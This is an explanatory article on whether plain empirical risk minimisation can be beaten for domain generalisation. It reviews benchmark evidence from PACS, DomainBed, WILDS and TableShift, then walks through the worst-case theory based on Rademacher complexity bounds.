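# Is empirical risk minimisation hard to beat for domain generalisation? The theory and the evidence

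## What is domain generalisation, and what would it mean to beat empirical risk minimisation?

Domain generalisation is the machine-learning problem of training a model on labelled data from several sources, called domains, and then using it on a source not used in training. Domains may be hospitals, cameras, patients or styles of image. A model that reads scans well at five hospitals can do badly at a sixth, where the scanners or the patients differ. The learner has no data from the new source during training, whereas in the related problem of domain adaptation it has at least unlabelled data.

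The simplest approach is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or pooling, which combines the training data from all domains and chooses the model with the lowest average loss. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods that try to do better by using information about which domain each example came from. Judging whether they succeed requires both evidence and a definition of "better".

### A concrete case: PACS

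Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, built PACS, a dataset that became a standard test. It is named after its four styles (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch) and has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. A researcher trains on three styles, tests on the fourth, repeats this until each style has been the test style, and averages the four accuracies.

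Li and colleagues thought earlier benchmarks were too easy because they consisted entirely of photographs. They found that a network trained only on the other domains was less accurate than one trained within the test domain, by an average of 20.2 per cent on PACS and 10.0 per cent on VLCS, an older benchmark made of four photo collections. They also included drawings for a practical reason, which is that sketches and particular styles of art are scarce, while anyone who needs more photographs can collect them.

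The table gives the number of images in each style, from *Fuse and Attend* (2022), and the accuracy of plain pooling when that style is unseen. The 2017 figures come from Li and colleagues, who used AlexNet, an early image network. The 2020 figures come from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which used the larger ResNet-50.

| Unseen style | Images | Pooling, AlexNet (2017) | Pooling, ResNet-50 (2020) |
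|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 1,670 | 87.7% | 97.8% |
| Art painting | 2,048 | 63.3% | 88.1% |
| Cartoon | 2,344 | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| Sketch | 3,929 | 54.1% | 79.1% |
| Average | | 67.1% | 85.7% |

Photos are the easiest unseen style, as expected, since AlexNet had already been trained on a large photo collection before it saw PACS. The average has kept rising. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports 98.6 per cent for pooling when it trains only a linear classifier on top of CLIP, a large model already trained on captioned images. All three results used pooling as the learning rule, so a fair comparison between pooling and a rival has to use the same underlying network for both.

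### Risk, and what pooling ignores

In the theory, a domain is a joint distribution $P$ of inputs $x$ and labels $y$. It determines which images turn up and which labels go with them. A model $f$ predicts $f(x)$, and a loss function $\ell$ scores the prediction against the true label, usually 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The risk of the model on $P$ is its expected loss:

$$L_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

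With the 0/1 loss this is just the error rate. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody has $P$ itself, only a sample from it. ERM therefore minimises the average over the sample. Given $n$ training domains with $m$ examples from each, it picks, out of a class $F$ of candidate models (say, every setting of the weights in one neural network),

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in F}\ \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f(x_{ij}),y_{ij}\big),$$

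where $x_{ij}$ is example $i$ from domain $j$. Every example has the same weight, $1/(mn)$. Move a labelled photo into the cartoon set and a labelled cartoon into the photo set, and the sum stays the same. Pooling cannot use the domain labels even where they would help.

Li and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both write the objective as an average of the domains' average losses. When domains differ in size, this gives each image in a smaller domain more weight. In PACS, a photo would count about 2.4 times as much as a sketch. Pooling all the images would weight them equally. In both versions, the model receives the image without any information about its domain.

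### Domains as random draws

So far we have assumed no connection between the training domains and the test domain, and without one, a method can't learn anything about the test domain from the training data. Arjovsky (2019) argues in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* that the problem has no solution without assumptions, and that no method works for every kind of shift.

Most of the theory assumes a two-level sampling model that Blanchard, Lee and Scott proposed in 2011 in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. In this model, $n$ training domains $P_1,\dots,P_n$ are drawn independently from a distribution over domains, $\mu$, and $m$ examples are then drawn independently from each. The test domain is one more independent draw from $\mu$. This applies the usual assumption of statistical learning to whole domains instead of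 single examples.

Blanchard and colleagues applied their method to flow cytometry, which measures the properties of individual cells in a blood sample. Each patient is a domain, each cell is an example, and the label records whether the cell is a lymphocyte, a type of white blood cell. Patients vary, but lymphocytes show certain tendencies in all of them, so it is reasonable to think of patients as draws from a common source. The researchers trained on 10 patients and tested on 25 others. On this one small dataset, their method, which also used the unlabelled cells of each test patient, misclassified 2.29 per cent of cells, only slightly fewer than the 2.32 per cent that pooling misclassified.

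The idea goes back to Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), as Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*. Baxter proposed an "environment" of related tasks, though his learner received labelled data from each new task. The name "domain generalisation" came later, from Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013) in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*.

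When sketches are the unseen style in PACS, $n$ is 3 and $m$ is roughly 2,000, so there are many images but very few domains.

### Transfer risk, excess risk and the worst case

Under the two-level model, the natural measure of success is the transfer risk, the expected loss on a domain newly drawn from $\mu$:

$$L_\mu(f)=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\,[L_P(f)].$$

Transfer risk is an average over domains, so it can be low even for a model that works very well for nine patients in ten and fails for the tenth.

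Some problems are harder than others, so the theory compares a learned model with the best that its class allows. Let $f^*$ be the model in $F$ with the lowest transfer risk. The excess risk of a learned model $\hat f$ is

$$L_\mu(\hat f)-L_\mu(f^*).$$

Suppose the best single network in the class $F$ would misclassify 10 per cent of images from a new style, on average, and the trained network misclassifies 14 per cent. The excess risk is then 4 points, which are due to limited data. No learning algorithm that chooses a network from $F$ can remove the other 10 points. A different network architecture or information about the test domain might, but either would change $F$.

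Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, then ask what the best conceivable algorithm could guarantee. Write $A(S)$ for the model that algorithm $A$ produces from training data $S$, and let $\mathcal{E}$ be a set of possible problems, each with its own $\mu$. The minimax excess risk is

$$M=\inf_{A}\ \sup_{\mu\in\mathcal{E}}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_S\big[L_\mu(A(S))\big]-L_\mu(f^*)\Big\}.$$

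We can read this as a game in which one player picks an algorithm and an opponent, who knows the choice, picks the problem in $\mathcal{E}$ on which that algorithm does worst. Suppose one method has an excess risk of 2 points on almost every problem but 10 points on a single unusual one, while another has 6 points on every problem. The second is better under the minimax criterion, however rarely the unusual problem occurs. Gouk and colleagues concede that the hardest problem may be one nobody would care about, which is partly why they restrict $\mathcal{E}$ to narrower sets.

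### Rademacher complexity

The bounds on excess risk need a measure of how easily a class of models can overfit. Rademacher complexity measures this by asking how well the class can fit pure noise. Take $m$ inputs, toss a fair coin for each to get random labels $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, find the model in $F$ that agrees with them best, and average over all tosses:

$$\hat R_S(F)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big].$$

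A class with just two models, one that always answers $+1$ and one that always answers $-1$, has a complexity of 1/2 on two inputs. Half the time the two coins agree, and one of the models fits them perfectly and scores 1. When the coins differ, both models score 0. A class that can produce all four labellings would score 1 every time, and a class with a single model would average 0.

More data makes noise harder to fit. For the two constant models, the complexity is about 0.08 with 100 inputs and about 0.04 with 400. Complexity falls at this rate, in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, for most classes of practical interest. A standard theorem links complexity to learning in a single domain. If the loss is between 0 and 1, the largest gap between true and empirical risk across the class is, in expectation, at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses.

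### How domains can differ

Under covariate shift, the inputs change from domain to domain, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. PACS is close to this, because pencil drawings look very different from photographs but a giraffe is labelled "giraffe" in both. A single function of the image is then right in every domain, though a limited class of models may not contain it. For example, if the true function is a curve, a straight line fitted to one stretch of it will be the wrong line for another stretch.

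Posterior drift is a change in the label probabilities large enough to change the best prediction. Zhu and colleagues take their main example from people who label text. Five annotators read the sentence "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life." Two called it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. If each annotator is a domain, the right answer for the same sentence differs between domains, so no single function of the sentence can be right for all of them. A milder disagreement may not change the best prediction. If 90 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another would call a sentence positive, "positive" is still the best guess for both.

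A spurious feature predicts the label in the training domains but is uninformative or misleading in others. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention object backgrounds as a common case. Suppose most horses in the training photos and paintings stand on grass. Green then predicts "horse", and a model trained on the pooled data will use it because doing so lowers the average loss, but a pencil sketch has no green. This can happen even under covariate shift, because the probability of "horse" given the whole image may be the same in every domain while the probability given only a patch of green differs.

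### The rivals

Most competing methods use the domain labels during training and then predict from the input alone, as ERM does. They fall into a few families:

- Feature alignment trains a network so that its internal features have similar distributions in every domain; a method called CORAL, for instance, matches their means and covariances.
- Invariance methods, of which invariant risk minimisation is the best known, look for features on which the same final classifier is optimal in all training domains.
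- Robust optimisation gives extra weight to the domains where the model's errors are largest.
- Augmentation creates new training examples, for instance by blending two images from different domains along with their labels.
- Meta-learning rehearses the real task by treating some training domains as if they were unseen and favouring changes to the model that help there.

### Four meanings of "hard to beat"

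People who say ERM is hard to beat often mean that no method scores clearly higher than well-tuned ERM on benchmark datasets such as PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that claim in 2020, though there were earlier hints of it. In 2017, Li and colleagues found that a network fine-tuned on pooled data beat every earlier purpose-built method on VLCS, although those methods, unlike the network, had to work with fixed features. Benchmark results like these support the claim only for the datasets, networks and tuning procedures tested.

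Gouk and colleagues mean, more generally, that no algorithm has a better worst-case rate. A rate describes how fast the excess risk shrinks as data accumulates. Their result covers methods nobody has invented yet, which no benchmark can test. But excess risks of $3/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$ have the same rate, and with three training domains a threefold reduction would be well worth having.

A hospital group choosing a method wants to know whether anything does better than empirical risk minimisation on its own problem. A worst-case theorem can't settle this, because a method built on a correct belief about how these particular hospitals differ may do better there and still have no better guarantee over the whole set $\mathcal{E}$. Benchmark averages don't settle it either, since a problem with strong posterior drift behaves quite differently from PACS.

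Finally, someone may care about the domain where accuracy is lowest. In the PACS experiments of Li and colleagues, a method called the domain separation network barely beat pooling on average, by 67.4 per cent to 67.1, but it led by 58.6 to 54.1 on sketches, the hardest style for both. It trailed by more than 4 points on photos. On product reviews, where each reviewer is a domain, the average and the low end favour different methods, though the evidence is weaker. Zhu and colleagues quote leaderboard results in which pooling has an average accuracy of 72.0 per cent, against 70.7 for a rival called LISA. For the reviewer at the tenth percentile of accuracy, LISA leads by 54.7 to 54.2. Pooling's tenth-percentile figure has an uncertainty of 0.8 points, so its lead on average is much better established than its deficit at the tenth percentile.

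## What did the benchmark comparisons find?

The claim that no method clearly outscores well-tuned ERM goes back to DomainBed, a software testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz presented in July 2020. By then researchers had published results for more than thirty domain generalisation algorithms, but they had used different datasets, networks and tuning procedures, so nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better algorithm. DomainBed runs every algorithm under the same conditions.

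### How DomainBed works

The testbed has seven image datasets, including PACS and VLCS. Office-Home has everyday objects in four styles, DomainNet is a much larger collection in six styles, and Terra Incognita has wildlife photographs from camera traps at four locations. The other two are artificial variants of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Rotated MNIST turns the digits by a different angle in each domain, and Colored MNIST colours them so that the relation between colour and label changes between domains.

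The 2020 version compares ERM with eight other algorithms, including CORAL, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and group DRO, a form of robust optimisation. The version Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published at a conference in 2021 compares it with thirteen. On the five datasets that don't consist of digit images, every algorithm starts from the same ResNet-50, already trained on a large photo collection, and uses the same random crops, flips and colour changes.

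Every algorithm also gets the same tuning budget. For each test domain, the software draws 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the strength of an invariance penalty, and trains a model with each. A selection rule then picks one of the 20. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameter draws, new initial weights and new data splits, so their error bars include chance variation from both tuning and training. They trained 45,900 networks for the 2020 version and 58,000 for the 2021 version.

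### Three rules for choosing a model

In ordinary supervised learning, researchers tune a model on held-out data from the distribution where it will be used. Domain generalisation provides no such data, so any substitute rests on an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore call an algorithm incomplete without a rule for model selection, and they compare three such rules.

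Training-domain validation sets aside 20 per cent of each training domain, pools the held-out data, and picks the model with the highest accuracy on it. This is sensible if the test domain resembles the training domains.

With three training domains, leave-one-domain-out validation trains three models for each combination of hyperparameters. Each model is trained on two domains and scored on the third. The researcher chooses the combination with the best average score and retrains with it on all three domains. This is the natural rule under the two-level model, because each held-out domain stands in for a new draw from $\mu$.

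Test-domain validation, also called the oracle, picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid benchmarking method, since the test domain is supposed to be unseen. They include it to find out how much a better selection method could help, and they check test-domain accuracy only once per combination of hyperparameters, at the end of training.

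### The scores

The table gives the average accuracy over the seven datasets, in per cent, for ERM and for the rival with the highest average.

| Selection rule | ERM, 2020 version | Best rival, 2020 | ERM, 2021 version | Best rival, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 67.0 | CORAL, 67.2 (+0.2) | 66.6 | CORAL, 67.5 (+0.9) |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | MMD, 64.7 (+0.9) | 63.2 | CORAL, 65.0 (+1.8) |
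| Test-domain (oracle) | 68.9 | MMD, 69.4 (+0.5) | 68.7 | CORAL, 69.2 (+0.5) |

MMD is a feature-alignment method like CORAL, but it compares whole distributions of features. Its leads in the 2020 version come entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, MMD averages about 0.3 points less than ERM under both rules. Colored MNIST also explains most of the poor results of leave-one-domain-out validation. ERM's accuracy on that dataset falls from 52.0 to 34.2 per cent under this rule, which accounts for 2.5 points of the 3.2-point drop in its overall average.

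Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state in the 2021 version that no competitor beats ERM by more than one point under any selection rule, but their table shows CORAL leading by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. They report that no improvement over ERM is statistically significant in a t-test at the 5 per cent level. They advise practitioners to use either ERM or CORAL.

CORAL's lead over ERM deserves more attention than it gets when people say "nothing beats ERM". Under training-domain validation in the 2021 version, CORAL ties with ERM on the two digit datasets and is ahead on the other five. The largest gap is on Office-Home, where CORAL scores 68.7 per cent and ERM 66.5. The standard error of that difference is about 0.4, so the gap is around five standard errors. Comparing thirteen rivals with ERM on seven datasets gives 91 such comparisons, and a few will look impressive by luck.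 But CORAL was also ahead on Office-Home in the 2020 version, by 1.1 points, so it may well have a small real advantage on images of this kind.

MMD's results are a reason not to read much into the rankings. It had the best average accuracy under two of the three rules in 2020 but the worst under training-domain validation in 2021. Most of the fall comes from DomainNet, where its accuracy dropped from 39.4 to 23.4 per cent. The second figure has a standard error of 9.5 points, so at least one of the three repetitions must have gone badly wrong.

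### Why earlier gains shrank

Before DomainBed, many papers had reported clear gains over ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that some of these papers didn't say how they chose hyperparameters, so they may have used the test data. In the 2021 version of the DomainBed results, ERM scores 46.1 per cent on Terra Incognita with training-domain validation and 53.0 per cent with test-domain validation. A researcher who tuned a new method on the test domain and compared it with ERM tuned on the training domains could therefore report a gain of nearly 7 points even if the new method were no better than ERM.

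Weak baselines were a second problem. Some earlier work used a smaller network, ResNet-18. In an ablation, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that switching ERM from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raised its average accuracy by 3.7 points, about four times CORAL's lead over ERM under training-domain validation.

Network size can't explain every case. Representation self-challenging (RSC) suppresses the features a network relies on most so that it has to learn others. Its published accuracy on PACS with a ResNet-50 was 87.8 per cent, but in DomainBed it scored 85.2 per cent with training-domain validation and 86.2 per cent with the oracle, slightly below ERM both times. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that their results do not refute the earlier papers, since a stronger implementation of a rival method might still beat ERM.

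*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) notes that even under DomainBed's protocol, information about the test domain can leak in through the researcher's choice of which hyperparameter range to search. It recommends evaluating each trained model on several test domains instead of one.

### Camera traps, hospitals and online comments

PACS and Office-Home consist largely of pictures in different styles, and ERM's strength may be peculiar to them. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) put together ten datasets in which the shifts come from real use, and compared ERM with CORAL, IRM and group DRO. They also had enough domains to use a better selection rule than DomainBed's. They tuned on domains that appeared in neither training nor testing, such as a third group of camera traps.

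| Dataset (domains) | Measure | ERM | Best rival | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (camera traps) | Macro F1 | 31.0 | CORAL, 32.8 | +1.8 |
| Camelyon17 (hospitals) | Accuracy | 70.3 | Group DRO, 68.4 | −1.9 |
| RxRx1 (laboratory batches) | Accuracy | 29.9 | CORAL, 28.4 | −1.5 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecular scaffolds) | Average precision | 27.2 | Group DRO, 22.4 | −4.8 |
| GlobalWheat (field imaging sessions) | Accuracy | 51.2 | Group DRO, 47.9 | −3.3 |
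| CivilComments (identities mentioned) | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | Group DRO, 70.0 | +14.0 |
| FMoW (regions and years) | Worst-region accuracy | 32.3 | CORAL, 31.7 | −0.6 |
| PovertyMap (countries, urban or rural) | Worst-group correlation | 0.45 | CORAL, 0.44 | −0.01 |
| Amazon (reviewers) | 10th-percentile accuracy | 53.8 | Group DRO, 53.3 | −0.5 |
| Py150 (code repositories) | Accuracy on names | 67.9 | CORAL and group DRO, 65.9 | −2.0 |

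ERM has the best score on eight of the ten datasets. Rival methods can also do much worse than ERM. On RxRx1, for example, IRM scores 8.2 per cent and ERM scores 29.9. A shortage of training domains does not explain all of these results, because the training sets include over 200 camera traps in iWildCam, about 5,000 reviewers in Amazon and over 40,000 scaffolds (groups of molecules with a similar structure) in OGB-MolPCBA.

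The 14-point win on CivilComments is real, but it isn't evidence about unseen domains, because all the groups in the test also appear in the training data. The task is to detect toxic comments, and the score is the accuracy on the worst-served group, where the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions. Group DRO puts extra weight on whichever group is doing worst, so it optimises nearly the same thing that the score measures. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM on this dataset to an implementation detail that shows the network more examples from the minority groups. Anyone whose problem is a neglected group within known data has good reason to try something other than plain ERM. For unseen domains, the only win in the table is CORAL's 1.8 points on iWildCam, where ERM's own runs have a standard deviation of 1.3.

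ERM came out ahead even though there was room for improvement. Koh and colleagues deliberately picked datasets on which accuracy falls a long way under the shift. When they replaced part of the FMoW training data with data from the test distribution, ERM's score rose from 32.3 to 48.6. The same kind of network can therefore do far better on those satellite images, but none of the three rival methods reached that level from the training domains alone.

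### Medicine

The best evidence here on computational pathology, the analysis of tissue slides by computer, is the Camelyon17 dataset in WILDS. It contains small patches from slides of lymph nodes, taken at five hospitals, and the model predicts whether each patch contains tumour. Differences in how the hospitals stain their slides probably account for most of the variation between hospitals. All three rival methods scored below ERM, but the results are too noisy to rank the methods reliably. The standard deviation between runs of the same method was between 6 and 8 points, so group DRO's deficit of 1.9 points is very weak evidence that it is worse than ERM.

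There is a possible counterexample in the diagnosis of eye disease from retinal photographs. *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that IRM and VREx, a method that penalises differences between the training domains' losses, improve significantly on ERM in the GRDBench benchmark. The paper presents a new method built on IRM, so its authors had an interest in IRM doing well and less reason to tune ERM hard. DomainBed was a response to this kind of comparison. The result would be more convincing if a group with no method of its own to promote repeated it with equal tuning for each algorithm.

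The evidence on clinical records comes from a benchmark of tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) collected 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from medicine, finance, education and public policy. Ten have at least two training domains, which domain generalisation methods need. One of these ten is predicting whether a patient in intensive care will die, where the domains are types of insurance. Another is predicting whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital within 30 days, where the domains are sources of admission. These differences between groups of patients may not resemble the differences between hospitals.

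Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, including IRM, VREx, CORAL, MMD and group DRO. They gave each method 100 tuning trials and selected models using training-domain data. No method consistently beat the standard baselines. The robust and domain generalisation methods tended to narrow the gap between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar domains, but they did so by becoming less accurate on the familiar ones, so the size of the gap alone is a misleading measure of whether they helped.

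The comparison is a flawed test of ERM because the strongest baselines were boosted decision trees, while the domain generalisation methods all trained a simple neural network. When trees beat a network with a CORAL penalty, the reason may be the type of model rather than the pooling of data. A fairer comparison is with the same neural network trained by ERM, which was also among the baselines. Gardner and colleagues tried some combinations of robust losses with better tabular networks, and the overall findings did not change, though they call that work exploratory.

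### Federated learning

In federated learning, hospitals or phones keep their data and share only updates to a common model. The data can't be pooled, so the equivalent of ERM is to combine the updates without treating domains specially. Zhu and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues (2024) as finding that this simple approach is hard to beat here too. This is much weaker evidence than the image benchmarks provide.

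### Re-runs and new benchmarks in 2026

The scores from 2020 to 2023 come from networks that researchers have largely replaced, but the pattern in those scores has held up better. In the largest recent test, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (September 2026), Napoli and Borin trained models to tell from a phone's motion sensors whether its owner is, for example, walking, running or climbing stairs. Across 410,400 runs, they compared ERM with twelve other training objectives on four kinds of network, and selected models with data from the training domains.

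Napoli and Borin tested two kinds of shift. In one, the unseen domain is a different dataset, with other people, phones and recording procedures. In the other, the people and the phone stay the same but the phone moves to another part of the body, say from the waist to the shin. No alternative objective significantly beat ERM on either. ERM++ did best on new datasets, but its gain of 0.8 points was not statistically significant, and it is itself a form of pooling with an improved training recipe. Several other objectives did significantly worse than ERM. CORAL, the strongest rival in DomainBed, was 2.0 points behind ERM on new datasets when Napoli and Borin averaged over all hyperparameter settings, and level with it on new body positions, so any advantage it has on images apparently does not extend to these data.

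Changing the network did help. Dynamic domain generalization (DDG), a component that adjusts the network's filters to each input, added a significant 1.4 points on new datasets with ERM still as the objective. Combining DDG with ERM++ raised the gain on new datasets to 2.9 points, and adding self-supervised pretraining brought the gain on new body positions to 4.9. These last two figures are probably slightly too high. Napoli and Borin ranked 260 combinations of objective, pretraining and architecture by accuracy on the test domains, so the top scores are partly due to luck.

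Checkpoint selection also still limits performance. For the pipelines that changed all three components, choosing checkpoints on the training domains recovered 53 per cent of the gain available to the oracle on new datasets and only 26 per cent on new body positions.

One large published gain shrank in a smaller re-run. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) repeats some of the standard experiments to test a new method. It includes IB-ERM, which adds to ERM a penalty on how much information the network's features carry. IB-ERM's published accuracy on Terra Incognita is 56.4 per cent, more than 10 points above the 46.1 that ERM scored in the 2021 version of DomainBed. In the re-run, IB-ERM scored 50.3 and ERM 49.0. On Office-Home, IB-ERM was 1.5 points behind ERM.

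Researchers are now extending the question to models that combine several kinds of input; *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites the DomainBed result as its direct motivation. As of October 2026, the broad comparisons agree that, with everything else equal, replacing the average loss with a different training objective has not consistently improved accuracy on unseen domains. There are individual wins, and CORAL's on Office-Home is the most convincing. The finding is fairly narrow and does not cover gains from better networks and pretraining, which ERM can use too.

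### What can a tie show?

A finding of "no significant difference" may mean that two methods are equally good, or that the experiment was too small to separate them. In the 2021 version of DomainBed, the published error bars imply a standard error of about 0.3 points for the difference between CORAL's and ERM's average scores, if we treat the seven datasets as independent. With three repetitions per method, a difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.9 points, to be significant in a t-test. CORAL led by 0.9 points, so the "not significant" result was borderline. The study would usually have missed a true advantage of half a point, but it would almost certainly have detected one of 3 points, the size of gain that many papers had claimed.

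Results on single datasets are noisier. On Terra Incognita, a rival would have needed a lead of more than 5 points over ERM to pass the same test. ERM's score there was 47.2 per cent in the 2020 version, 46.1 in 2021 and 49.0 in the 2026 re-run, a range wider than most of the margins at issue. Results on Camelyon17 are noisier still, and a researcher would need over 90 runs each of ERM and group DRO to bring the standard error of the difference between them down to one point.

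Extra runs reduce the noise from random seeds, but they don't add domains. PACS has only four styles, and a method that suits sketches will look good in every repetition. Each style should count as one observation in a claim about unseen styles, and four observations can't support much of a generalisation. This is a reason to give more weight to agreement between results on photographs, satellite images, hospital records and motion sensors than to the error bars within any one benchmark.

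A small search budget could also make a good method look weak. Rival methods usually have at least one more hyperparameter than ERM, so 20 random trials search their settings less thoroughly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that running more than 20 trials made no significant difference, and the 100 trials in TableShift did not change the pattern either.

A tie is also less surprising than it looks, because most rivals contain ERM as a special case. CORAL, for example, is ERM when the weight on its penalty is zero. With perfect selection, such a method could never do worse than ERM, and it would do better whenever the penalty helped. When it only ties, the penalty may be useless, or validation on the training domains may fail to pick a setting where it helps. DomainBed's oracle scores help to distinguish these explanations, because validating on the test domain makes selection much less of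 an obstacle. The best rival's oracle score was still only 0.5 points above ERM's, so poor selection was probably not hiding a large gain for those algorithms on those datasets.

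## Why does theory say that no general method can do much better?

In the May 2024 version of their paper, Gouk and colleagues base their worst-case argument on two bounds. The first is an upper bound on ERM's excess risk that holds for every problem in a given set. The second is a lower bound on any algorithm's excess risk on the hardest problem in that set. If adding data shrinks both bounds at the same rate, no algorithm has a better worst-case rate than ERM.

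The set here contains all covariate-shift problems, however much the inputs differ between domains. Gouk and colleagues consider only two labels, so the example task is to decide whether a picture shows a giraffe (+1) or not (−1).

### An upper bound for pooling

A model can look better in training than it is for two reasons. The training domains may be unusually easy for it, and so may the particular pictures drawn from them. Write $\hat L_S(f)$ for the average loss of model $f$ on the training data. Then

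$$L_\mu(f)-\hat L_S(f)=\underbrace{L_\mu(f)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n L_{P_j}(f)}_{\text{domain gap}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n L_{P_j}(f)-\hat L_S(f)}_{\text{example gap}}.$$

More pictures from the same domains shrink the example gap but do nothing about the domain gap.

The learner chooses its model after seeing the data, so it isn't enough for these gaps to be small for any one model. A flexible class will usually contain some model that does well on the training styles and badly elsewhere, and ERM may pick it. Gouk and colleagues therefore bound the largest gap over the whole class $F$, using a technique called symmetrisation. Mohri's lecture slides, *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, go through the same steps for a single domain. The steps for the domain gap are as follows.

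1. Imagine a second set of $n$ domains, drawn from $\mu$ independently of the training domains. A fixed model's average risk on this second set equals its transfer risk in expectation. The largest domain gap is therefore, in expectation, no larger than the largest difference between a model's average risks on the two sets.
2. Pair each training domain with an imagined one. Both come from $\mu$, so swapping them leaves the expected value unchanged. Toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap, and the difference for pair $j$ acquires a random sign $\sigma_j$.
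3. Separate the two sets again. The largest value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest values, so the expected gap is at most twice

$$\bar R_n=\mathbb{E}_{P_1,\dots,P_n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\sigma_j L_{P_j}(f)\Big].$$

This is a Rademacher complexity with whole domains in place of examples. It is large if, when coin flips split the domains into two groups, $F$ usually contains a model that does badly on one group and well on the other.

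The same three steps work for the example gap, with each picture paired with a fresh one from the same domain. They give twice $R_{mn}$, the ordinary Rademacher complexity of the losses on all $mn$ training pictures. Gouk and colleagues cite the standard single-domain theorem at this point. That theorem requires every example to come from one distribution, which isn't true here, but the proof survives because a picture and its replacement do share a distribution. The result is their Theorem 2:

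$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\big(L_\mu(f)-\hat L_S(f)\big)\Big]\le 2R_{mn}+2\bar R_n.$$

Since the bound covers every model in $F$ at once, it applies to a network trained with CORAL or IRM as much as to one trained by ERM. What distinguishes ERM is that it has the lowest training loss. To use this, write its excess risk as

$$\big[L_\mu(\hat f)-\hat L_S(\hat f)\big]+\big[\hat L_S(\hat f)-\hat L_S(f^*)\big]+\big[\hat L_S(f^*)-L_\mu(f^*)\big].$$

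The middle bracket is never positive, because no model in $F$ has a lower training loss than $\hat f$. The last bracket averages to zero, because $f^*$ does not depend on the training data. That leaves the first bracket, the gap between ERM's transfer risk and its training loss, which Theorem 2 bounds. So the expected excess risk of ERM is also at most $2R_{mn}+2\bar R_n$, which is Theorem 3.

To turn this into a rate, we need to know how fast $\bar R_n$ falls. If we replace each domain's risk by the loss on a single picture from that domain, we only add noise, and noise can't lower the expected maximum. Hence $\bar R_n$ is at most the ordinary complexity of $n$ examples. For typical classes that is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, while $R_{mn}$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{mn}$. Up to a constant, ERM's excess risk is therefore at most

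$$\frac1{\sqrt{mn}}+\frac1{\sqrt n}.$$

The table shows the two terms for a dataset the size of PACS, with three training domains of about 2,000 pictures each, and for some alternatives.

| Training domains $n$ | Pictures per domain $m$ | Domain term $1/\sqrt n$ | Example term $1/\sqrt{mn}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.577 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 0.577 | 0.006 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.289 | 0.013 |
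| 12 | 2,000 | 0.289 | 0.006 |

With three domains, the domain term is about 45 times the example term. Collecting four times as many pictures in the same three styles reduces the total by about 1 per cent, but spreading the original 6,000 over twelve styles nearly halves it. Each of these figures must still be multiplied by a constant that depends on the class of models, so they are not error rates.

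### The upper bound does not need covariate shift

Gouk and colleagues state Theorems 2 and 3 for covariate-shift problems, but their proof never uses that assumption. The symmetrisation step requires only that each domain assigns a risk to each model, so the risks can vary because the pictures change or because the labelling does. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022), the original version of the paper, gives an upper bound with the same rate and explicitly allows the inputs, the label probabilities or both to differ between domains.

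Without covariate shift, however, the guarantee may be of little use. Suppose half of all domains label every picture one way and the other half label it the opposite way. Every model then has a transfer risk of 50 per cent, and therefore zero excess risk. ERM does as well as the best single model, but that model is no better than random guessing.

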